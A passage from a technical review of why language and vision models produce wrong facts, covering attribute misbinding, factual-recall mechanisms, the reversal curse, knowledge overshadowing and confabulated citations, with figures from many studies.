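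The researchers asked the same questions with a blank grey image to measure how each model tended to answer from the words alone. This tendency correlated only weakly with the errors (0.07 to 0.18), which counts against the idea that expectations from language cause most of them. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" with the real image correlated much more strongly (0.76 to 0.84), but that is almost true by definition, since the model says yes exactly when the difference is positive.

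For colours, the evidence from the image usually favoured the correct answer, but not strongly enough. Requiring stronger evidence before answering yes reduced false positives by 12 to 17 percentage points, although the models then missed more colours that were present. For materials such as leather, paper and rubber, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a clear signal in its middle layers that became weak or misleading in the final layers. Some apparent errors came from the labels. Excluding objects that looked metallic reduced the error rate for "steel" from 45.5% to 4.5%.

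None of these faults requires a second object. If a model calls a denim jacket leather and nothing else in the picture is leather, the answer is a fabrication rather than a recombination error. Zhang and colleagues' main analysis did not separate such cases from those in which another object had the attribute, so some of the errors could be misbindings. A high rate of wrong colours or materials is therefore not by itself evidence of interference.

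Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, used questions whose wrong options help to identify the type of error. For colour questions, one wrong option was usually the colour of another object in the image, and the other was unrelated. In the main test, the three models chose the other object's colour in 62–77% of their errors, whereas random choice between the wrong options would give 50%. Only one model's figure was clearly above 50%. A model might also pick a colour because it is prominent in the image, without linking it to the wrong object. On other kinds of question, similar preferences sometimes persisted when the image was blank, so language alone can produce part of the pattern.

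The study mainly tested whether fine-tuning against such near-miss options, known as hard negatives, improves binding in general, and found that it did not. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved from 53% to 60% overall, but the gains were in spatial relations and counting, while colour accuracy stayed at 79%. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve significantly, and Idefics2-8B did not change. On a separate test of spatial relations, LLaVA-NeXT-7B rose from 63% to 86%, and most of that gain required spatial questions in training. The training seems to have taught the model about spatial relations rather than a general ability to join features. This is compatible with the interference view, which does not predict that such training would provide a general solution.

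Across 200 images, Chodavarapu also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and false claims that an object was present (r ≈ −0.05). This result is consistent with interference causing attribute errors, because a model can tell whether a picture contains a dog without binding any features to it. But it is a reason not to use interference to explain hallucinations in general.

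### Current models

The best models still make mistakes on simple images, though far fewer than in 2024. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading providers on questions people find easy. The top five were right on 96–98% of single attempts, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which used harder questions about scenes, attributed 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found models consistently weak at tasks people do easily, from reading text to tracking objects.

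These figures do not measure how often current models misbind. The perceptual failures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* include misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces, and neither requires a wrongly joined feature. Even when a question requires binding, a model can get it wrong for other reasons. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model might give a neighbouring letter's colour because it attached that colour to the third letter, or because it miscounted and chose the wrong letter. Asking for the letter as well as its colour would help to distinguish these errors, since a model that names the right letter with its neighbour's colour has not simply miscounted.

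Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved answers much less on visual questions than on text. This may be partly because reasoning in words, unlike pointing, doesn't necessarily direct the model's attention back to individual objects, but they did not test this.

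## The view that stored facts can also be wrongly bound

In the experiments so far, the links between entities and attributes came from a text or an image. But a model might also say that the capital of Thailand is Paris when the prompt mentions no other country. Tags and list positions can't directly explain this error, because the prompt contains no second pair to confuse with the first. To call it a binding failure, researchers would have to show that the weights also store such links, and that these can become mixed up or go unused.

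### How a model recalls a stored fact

A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Researchers call Beats Music the subject, ownership the relation and Apple the attribute. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J answer such prompts and found three steps.

1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. This step is called enrichment.
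2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to select an attribute from the subject's vector and bring it to the last token. This step is called extraction.

To see what enrichment adds, the researchers converted the subject's vector into scores for every word in the vocabulary. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high score shows only that the vector is related to a word, not that the model has stored a false fact about Sukarno. But the Sukarno example does suggest that attributes of other entities can be present when the model selects an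 attribute to extract.

Geva and colleagues looked for the other steps by blocking attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, mainly in earlier layers. Attention heads performed the extraction in about 70% of predictions, and many of these heads stored links between subjects and attributes in their weights. The researchers analysed only correct answers, so the three steps describe successful recall.

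*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a version of this account the canonical picture, but other studies have found that stored facts are less neatly located than it suggests. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers must process "Angela Merkel" for a model to name German as her mother tongue. They gave the other layers vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, and looked for a set of layers from which none could be removed without losing the correct answer. Counting the initial embedding, these sets averaged six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B. For about 80% of facts, a different set also worked, although it is unclear whether the models use it in ordinary runs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found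 that early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recall in Qwen-based models. A stored link is therefore unlikely to be a single item that could be swapped with another, as a tag can.

### Recall as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at extraction, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each attention head added to the logit of each possible answer, and whether that contribution came from the subject or the relation. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", several kinds of components raise the logit for "Italy".

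Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote its attributes, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads attend to both. Feed-forward layers at the last token also promote many countries. Each contribution may be too weak or unselective to determine the answer alone, but "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation support it.

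The subject heads are not very selective. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still promoted "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. It usually does no harm because the relation heads promote countries rather than sports.

The same arithmetic suggests how a model could output another entity's attribute. The following invented logits are for a model completing "The capital of Thailand is", first with a strong signal from the subject and then with a weak one.

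| Source of the contribution | Bangkok, strong signal | Paris, strong signal | Bangkok, weak signal | Paris, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation heads and feed-forward layers | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

With the strong signal, Bangkok leads by 3 points, and softmax gives it 95% of the probability shared by the two cities. With the weak signal, it trails by 0.5 points and gets 38%. The relation heads' preference for Paris is the same in both cases. Chughtai and colleagues did find that each relation head favours some answers over others, largely regardless of the subject.

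In this example, no component links Thailand to Paris. Whether the error is a binding failure depends on why the subject's signal is weak. If the model barely learned Thailand's capital, it has fallen back on a default answer because its knowledge is weak. If the weights contain a good link between Thailand and Bangkok but the prompt does not activate it, the error would be a binding failure, although one without a false link.

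The pattern of errors could help distinguish a default answer from a true exchange. A model that defaults to "Paris" should give that answer for many countries whose signal is weak, while still giving the right capital for France. In an exchange, two particular countries should each get the other's capital. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this, because they kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten top-scoring tokens.

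*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that a similar division of labour can be enough for recall. It constructs a one-layer network, with attention but no feed-forward layers, in which a relation head and a subject head together select the right attribute. The subject head filters out attributes that belong to other subjects. If that filter weakened, the network should give an answer of the right type but for the wrong subject.

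### Failures of enrichment and failures of extraction

Recall could fail because the right attribute never reaches the subject's vector, or because later attention fails to select it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They gave about 80,000 prompts to Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and converted the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They classed a wrong answer as an extraction error if the right answer ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer, and as an enrichment error otherwise.

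| | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama-2's errors | 22% | 78% |
| Share of Pythia's errors | 30% | 70% |
| Share of GPT-J's errors | 67% | 33% |
| Association between subject and right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Wrong answer survives noise | 86% | 45% |

The last three rows are averages over the three models. Association strength is the inner product of the subject's and answer's input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. In both kinds of error, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. In extraction errors both associations were strong, so the right answer was still available.

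In the noise test, Yu and colleagues added random numbers to the subject's embeddings and checked whether the model came to prefer the right answer. This happened much more often for extraction errors. They suggest that in these cases the model had already retrieved the right answer and had only to select it. But noise also makes the subject less distinct, which could weaken its association with the wrong answer. The result could therefore be explained by strong associations as well as by an unused link.

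Causal tests support the division. Yu and colleagues took internal outputs from runs in which noise had made the model prefer the right answer and inserted them, one at a time, into runs that produced errors. Early feed-forward outputs at the subject mattered most for enrichment errors, and late attention outputs at the end of the prompt mattered most for extraction errors. The evidence from uncertainty is weaker. The paper states that models were less certain when making enrichment errors, but its figures show slightly more uncertainty for extraction errors (4.76 versus 4.54).

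An extraction error resembles a binding failure in which the model has the link but does not use it. However, the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary contains 320 tokens, and the right answer needed to be among them in only one of 32 layers. It could meet that test even if the model lacks the link, because the subject's vector promotes many words of the same kind, as Sukarno's promoted several Asian places. Yu and colleagues also did not check whether the wrong answers belonged to other entities, so the shares do not measure how often these models made recombination errors.

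### What later work made of the distinction

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adopted both categories largely unchanged. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) drew the line differently in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by testing whether a wrong answer depends on the subject. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". On Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) met this standard. The standard is strict, since many correct answers also fall below that average.

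Their example of an associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Chicago is connected with Obama, but through a different relation. In the additive account, it would receive support both from that connection and from being a city. The error joins the right person to the wrong relation, which is one of the two near misses that Dai and colleagues described for facts in a prompt.

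Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors and correct answers passed through the same stages of recall. This is partly a result of their method, because they sorted the errors by attention to the subject. But corrupting the subject's own vector, which played no part in the sorting, also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. Methods that detect errors from internal vectors scored 0.48–0.69 on associated errors and 0.86–0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The recall process can therefore run normally and still produce the wrong attribute.

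Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated stored facts from recallable ones by behaviour alone, which let them test closed models. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. They counted it as recallable if the model could correctly answer all four questions about it without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction. Models in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%.

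These recall failures differ from extraction errors. A fact might be in the weights but never reach the subject's vector. Yu and colleagues would class this as an enrichment error, so an enrichment error does not prove that the model lacks the fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar division by testing whether an error is stable. It calls a wrong answer a semantic illusion if the model can answer an equivalent question correctly, and a confabulation if the error persists when the wording and sampling settings change. A semantic illusion shows that the model could access the fact in some form, but it does not show which part of recall failed.

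### The reversal curse as a binding problem

The strongest argument that stored facts have a binding problem is based on the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often fails to name Mary Stone's husband. Wang and Sun (2025) propose two causes in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*

The first proposed cause is inconsistency. A model represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name and in its upper layers when it predicts her name, and it may never connect the two representations. It would then be able to recall Mary when given Tom, but not Tom when given Mary. The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which the representations of different entities overlap, so that learning about one entity changes the representation of another.

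The effect of entanglement follows from the way training updates weights. Suppose the feed-forward layer that forms the vectors for two people has hidden activations α for one person and β for the other. If V is the layer's matrix of output weights, then, leaving out some details of the layer, the two people's vectors are

a = Vα and b = Vβ

Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the training loss with respect to a and b. They point in the directions that would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the other way. Both vectors depend on the same weights, and a training step of size η changes those weights by

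ΔV = −η(g_a αᵀ + g_b βᵀ)

If the activations stay the same, the first person's vector changes by

Δa = ΔV α = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

The last term comes entirely from the other person. If the training step contains a fact about the second person only, g_a is zero, and the changes are

Δa = −η(α·β) g_b and Δb = −η‖β‖² g_b

The first person's vector moves in the same direction as the second's, in proportion to the overlap α·β, so it does not move if the activations do not overlap. In an invented example, α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), where the middle unit responds to the surname "Smith" that both people share. The overlap is 1 and ‖β‖² is 2, so storing a fact about the second Smith moves the first's vector half as far as the second's.

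Smolensky's scheme has a similar overlap term, but it takes effect at retrieval, whereas here the mixing happens in training and stays in the weights. The derivation suggests that people with similar names should be easier to confuse, which would naturally lead to merged biographies of namesakes. The tag account of facts in a prompt predicts no such effect.

### What the reversal experiments found

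To test their explanation, Wang and Sun first trained transformers on invented facts in which each entity had its own vector instead of a name. The training data gave both directions for some pairs, so that the networks could learn the rule, and only one direction for others. On the missing directions, the networks' mean reciprocal rank was 0.81–0.98. This score is an average in which each question counts as 1 if the network ranks the right answer first, 0.5 if it ranks it second, and so on.

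The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Ordinary transformers trained to predict the next token now got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, whatever their depth. They had managed the task without names, so the architecture itself does not rule out learning reversal.

To address inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained networks to predict an entity's internal vector instead of the next word of its name. These networks learned to reverse many facts, but did worse as more entities shared each name token. In some deeper networks, performance fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared a token. Making the networks wider helped only a little. Replacing part of the network with a memory layer, which in effect gave every name its own slot, helped much more. The two versions had nearly the same number of effective parameters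 in that part (61.1 and 61.4 million), so a lack of capacity does not explain the difference.

The memory layer did not help ordinary transformers, so separating the entities was not enough while the inconsistency remained. The remedies also relied on information that a model would not normally have. The researchers had to specify where in the network the entity vectors were. The memory layer worked because each name belonged to exactly one entity, and it would be a handicap when one person has two names.

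These experiments are good evidence that shared name tokens interfere with learning. They are weaker evidence about false statements, because Wang and Sun measured how highly the networks ranked the right answer, not whose attributes the networks gave when they were wrong. Inconsistency also means that one entity has two unconnected representations. This is a binding failure in that the model cannot retrieve the pair from one side, but it does not explain why the model would name another woman's husband.

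The reversal curse also has explanations that don't involve confusion between entities. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the route they traced runs one way, from an enriched subject to its attribute, so training in that direction should not build a route back. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse at zero. That proof does not cover Wang and Sun's networks, which were trained on many facts in both directions and still failed once the entities had names.

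Learning to answer in reverse does not require a unified representation either. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of a sentence, which taught them to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. On facts about fictional celebrities, accuracy reached 86% for BERT-Large and 45% for Gemma-3 4B. Accuracy fell to zero if training never required the models to predict the entity that answered the reversed question.

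Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not identify whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. This supports Wang and Sun's claim that models lack a single representation of the fact. It also means that a model can answer correctly in both directions without a single representation.

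Calderon and colleagues question whether the reverse link is missing. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers conclude that models have the association in both directions but cannot always produce the answer. However, multiple choice may not require a reverse link. A model choosing Mary Stone's husband from four names could recall who each man's wife is, using only forward links. Reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, perhaps because it let the model generate candidates and check them in the same way.

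### Does removing attention change the errors?

If the mechanisms that bind facts in a prompt also caused errors with stored facts, changing those mechanisms should change both kinds of error. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of models of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each pair had a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba model, a state-space model that carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. All the models were trained on the same text and used the same tokens.

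In the first test, the largest Pythia and Mamba models each answered three of 200 questions about obscure facts correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. Removing attention therefore made no visible difference to the failure rate, but with scores this close to zero, neither model could have done much worse than the other. A model that never learned a fact has no link to lose, so these questions could hardly have revealed a binding failure. The comparison also did not record whether the wrong answers belonged to similar entities. A better test would use facts that both models usually know and check where the occasional wrong answers come from.

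Pythia repeated false statements from the prompt more often than Mamba did when they contradicted stored facts. The researchers took 111 better-known facts, such as national capitals, and planted a false version of each among unrelated true statements. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. At 1.4 billion, the figures were 648 and 186. A failure to use the prompt does not fully explain Mamba's lower rates, since Mamba-2.8B answered correctly in seven of eight cases where the planted statement was true and the model had not stored the fact. Mamba's larger store of facts does not fully explain them either, since a gap remained on facts that both models had stored. For the largest pair, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 such cases and Mamba in 210.

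A model that repeats a falsehood planted in its prompt has correctly retrieved the link that the prompt supplied, so it has not made a binding error. The result shows that architecture affects how much weight a model gives to the prompt when the prompt contradicts a stored fact. It cannot be attributed to attention alone, because Pythia and Mamba differ in other ways too, and Mamba may read a planted statement less reliably when it conflicts with what the model has stored. All these models were also small and had no training to follow instructions.

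Hybrid models combine attention with a fixed-size recurrent state, so the two forms of memory can be compared within one network. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, then kept only one form of memory before asking a question. The models retained 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items when they had only the information stored for attention, and retrieved no items when they had only the recurrent state.

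The recurrent state retained some information about the text. After a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only this state often accepted "sunlight" as a word from the list, but they rarely did so when the list contained only one of its parts. This closely resembles people's memory conjunction errors and suggests that the state kept the parts but lost which ones occurred together. However, the models, like people, may have accepted the word merely because both parts seemed familiar.

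Part of the effect could also come from erasing half of a memory that the model normally uses as a whole. A fixed-size state does not always lose the links, since Mamba-2.8B has no other memory of the text and could still retrieve planted facts. The hybrids may have learned to rely on attention for exact lookup because it was available. Their errors show how a compressed memory can keep parts without the links between them, but these errors concern words in a prompt. Afendulev and colleagues did not test whether facts stored in the weights lose their links in the same way.

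## The rival view: frequent associations and weak knowledge

The explanations so far all place the fault in the link between an entity and its attribute. But a model could also join facts wrongly without a link breaking. It might give the answer that usually follows most of the words in the question, or it might know little about the subject and give a plausible answer.

### How a common fact hides a rarer one

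When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses the rarer one that the question calls for. The paper divides a question into two parts. The shared words, "A famous … in North Korea is", fit many facts, and the distinguishing word, "singer", determines which of those facts the question is about. If the distinguishing word has too little effect, the model answers as though the question contained only the shared words.

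To measure the effect, the researchers compare two rates. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the popular answer to the question it belongs to. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives the same answer to the rarer question, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR

If a model gives the popular answer to 80% of the popular questions and 60% of the rarer ones, R is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. An R of 1 means that changing the distinguishing word doesn't change how often the model gives the popular answer. The division matters because a model that has barely learned the popular answer will seldom give it to either question.

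The same group had introduced the idea a year earlier in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They asked Olmo-7B, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Fei-Fei Li, but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. With a count of zero, it is hard to tell whether common knowledge suppressed rarer knowledge or the model had little rarer knowledge to suppress. Distinguishing the two requires training data in which the rarer fact definitely appears.

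### The log-linear law

In their 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. The statements in each group were identical except for a distinguishing sequence and the answer it led to. Many of these sequences led to one popular answer, and a few led to a rarer one. Every statement was true by construction, so false training data could not have caused the models' errors.

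The researchers varied one quantity at a time:

- popularity P, the number of popular statements divided by the number of rarer ones, from 2 to 100
- length L, the length of the shared and distinguishing parts together divided by that of the distinguishing part, from 1 to 100
- model size S, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters

In the North Korean example, L is 7, because there are six shared words and one distinguishing word. The relative hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

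R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript zero are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount, α log 2, to R. The law can hold only over a limited range, because HR can't exceed 1.

Popularity should affect how well a model learns exceptions. If 100 statements in a group lead to the popular answer and one leads to the other, a model that ignores the part that distinguishes them is right about 99% of the time. At a ratio of 2 to 1, it is right only 67% of the time, so learning the difference would improve its accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which a model applies a usually reliable pattern to an exception.

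They then used the fitted lines to predict the errors of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the observed rate. Zhang and colleagues also used invented facts in their 2024 experiments. They found that Llama-2-7B's relative hallucination rate for the dates of events was 46% at a ratio of 10:1 and 71% at 100:1. For questions containing "not", it was already 73% at 10:1.

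The evidence from commercial models is much more limited. GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive when the box was opened. It answered 50% when a longer prompt described the rest of the thought experiment. The longer text increases L, as the law requires, but it also makes the prompt much more like the familiar version.

### Decoding against the common answer

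Zhang and colleagues also used the idea to correct errors without retraining the model. Their method, CoDA, removes words from the prompt in turn to find one whose removal barely changes the predictions. It then scores each candidate answer y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without that word)

Suppose the question asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the overshadowed word is "African". Suppose also that Bengio has a probability of 0.30 with the word and 0.32 without it, while an African researcher has 0.05 with it and 0.01 without it. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is −0.06 for Bengio and 1.6 for the African researcher, so the method chooses the African researcher even though that name is less probable.

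Compared with choosing the most probable token at each step, Llama-2-7b-chat improved from 28.8% to 41.9% on MemoTrap, which includes proverbs with an unusual required ending, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on NQ-Swap, where the context conflicts with what a model has learned. Mistral-7B improved from 21.6% to 49.5% on the artificial overshadowing task. Gains on other parts of these tests were smaller, and most answers were still wrong.

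These gains complicate the rival view. CoDA adds no facts, so in the cases it corrects, the distinguishing word must already have raised the right answer's probability. The model therefore contains some overshadowed facts, but they affect its prediction too weakly to determine it. This resembles a binding failure in which the model has a link but does not use it.

### Tracing an error to words in the training data

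Overshadowing concerns two competing facts, but a few words can also trigger a false answer almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe a prompt about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would have fit, but the model answered Elton John, who was born in England. "Successful singer" and "El" outweighed "born in New York". Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made the model even more likely to answer Elton John, because John wrote songs for the film.

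Sun and colleagues call such a set of words a subsequence, because the words keep their order but need not be next to each other. The strength of its association with an output is

Ψ(output, subsequence) = log [ p(output | subsequence in prompt) / p(output) ]

This is positive if the subsequence makes the output more likely than usual. If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up, and the model gives the false answer when its total is higher than the right answer's. The formula covers both parts of the rival view. The model makes a confident error when the false answer has a much stronger association, as in overshadowing. When neither answer has a strong association, as with a very rare fact, the outcome is close to chance.

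To find the words responsible for a false output, the researchers generated 512 variants of the prompt by replacing some of its tokens, then searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with that output. They tested this subsequence, which could be up to half the original prompt, by keeping it and filling the rest with other material, sometimes random tokens. The same false output reappeared 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the words chosen by the best competing method.

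For Olmo-7B, they could also check the training data. Subsequences tended to reproduce an error more often when more of the documents containing them also contained the false output (a correlation of 0.72). This is good evidence that many errors follow co-occurrences in training. But two things can appear in the same document without any statement that one belongs to the other, so the correlation does not show what the model had learned about the right answer.

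Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, provide causal evidence. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one. They then further trained three models on text that emphasised one shared fact for one person and a different shared fact for the other. As the imbalance grew, models asked a question mentioning a shared fact increasingly favoured the person whose text had emphasised it. The effect varied about tenfold between models (slopes of 0.05 for Llama-3.2 and 0.53 for Ministral-3). However, the researchers measured a shift in preference, which may be too small to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

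### Errors about famous and obscure subjects

If association and ignorance are separate causes, they should produce errors about different subjects. Cheang and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3-8B. They classed a wrong answer as associated when it depended strongly on the subject, and they divided subjects into three groups by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages.

| | Least visited subjects | Most visited subjects |
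|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Nearly all errors about obscure subjects were unassociated, since a model must have learned something about a person before that information can lead to an error. For the most visited subjects, 14 of every 48 errors (29%) were associated.

The two kinds of error also responded differently to training. The researchers trained one copy of the model to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering questions it got right. It then declined 82% of new questions that produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it could answer correctly. Another copy, trained on associated errors instead, declined only 33% of the questions that produced them. This fits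 the group's earlier finding that associated errors and correct answers pass through the same stages of recall.

Similar processing does not rule out a binding failure. A model could give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because the two are strongly associated, or because it fails to keep track of which relation connects them.

### Weak knowledge as a weak signal

The other half of the rival view starts from the limited space in which a model stores facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, treat recall as a signal that has to stand out from noise. A model stores more facts than its vectors have dimensions, so the vectors for different facts overlap. When it retrieves fact i, the result is

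rᵢ = vᵢ·vᵢ + Σ vᵢ·vⱼ

where the first term is the fact's own signal and the sum is interference from every other fact j. For roughly random vectors of length one with d dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model therefore has a lower interference floor, and a fact that appears more often in training has a stronger signal. The model recalls the fact when the signal is above the floor.

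Smith and colleagues tested the idea by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference for relevance and for how well its title, authors, year, journal and identifier matched a real publication. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the scores followed

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ T + c)

where N is the number of parameters, T the number of scholarly works on the topic, c a constant, and σ an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Starting from a quality of 0.5, a model with ten times as many parameters should reach 0.81, while a topic with ten times as many works should reach 0.61. Together, the two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality.

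The errors changed along the curve. At the bottom, models filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. In the middle, models often cited a real paper but got some of its details wrong. These are the most likely recombination errors, but the score does not show whether a wrong year or journal came from another paper.

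The study was also observational. The number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, and the researchers did not measure the overlaps inside the models. If interference causes the errors, it isn't clearly a rival explanation to binding failure, because Wang and Sun's account of entangled entities also depends on overlapping representations. The two explanations differ in whether the overlap only obscures the right answer or brings in the attribute of a particular other entity.

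### What a model retrieves for an invented name

Fictional people provide a cleaner case, because a model never learned a link between them and any fact, so it cannot have lost one. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, two similar unfinished sentences that ended with "invented the". One was about Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, and the other was about Ludvig von Vogelkirche, a fictional person born in 1859. The model completed the first with "Tesla coil" and the second with "first practical electric motor".

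Tuomi subtracted one sentence's internal vectors from the other's and converted the difference into word scores. Tesla's side included "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's contained only pieces of his name, such as "Vog" and "von". The result was similar when the real and invented names had the same number of tokens.

The model's confidence did not always reveal the difference. It was almost equally confident about the heights of the real Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn. For Mount Cook, the readout contained words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while for Silverhorn it contained only plausible numbers. Tuomi used one small model and a few hand-picked pairs, and the method can miss information that does not correspond to particular words, but there is no reason to expect the model to hold facts about people who do not exist.

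The electric motor is a real invention, so the completion looks much like a recombination error even though no link could have failed. The same could happen with a real person a model has learned little about. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave similarly when asked about nonexistent concepts and rare ones.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes how a frequent association can fill such a gap. The training data contained artificial people whose surnames predicted one of their attributes, with varying reliability. When the link was strong, models tended to give people absent from the training data the attribute that went with their surname. Methods for detecting false answers also performed worse as the link became stronger. Wang and Sun's binding account predicts more confusion between people with similar names, but an attribute shared by most people with the same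 surname could produce the same errors without the model confusing any two of them.

Not all evidence links errors to rarity. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a medical concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models hallucinated its code. However, a concept's frequency in hospital notes may poorly reflect its frequency in training data, and recalling an arbitrary code is different from recalling an ordinary fact.

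Rarity can also make a fact harder to recall without preventing a model from storing it. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. For these models, "weak knowledge" often means poor access to a stored fact.

### Do larger models make more of these errors?

The overshadowing law seems to conflict with the findings on references, because it predicts more errors in larger models. Part of the conflict arises because Smith and colleagues scored how good the references were, while R counts only one kind of wrong answer.

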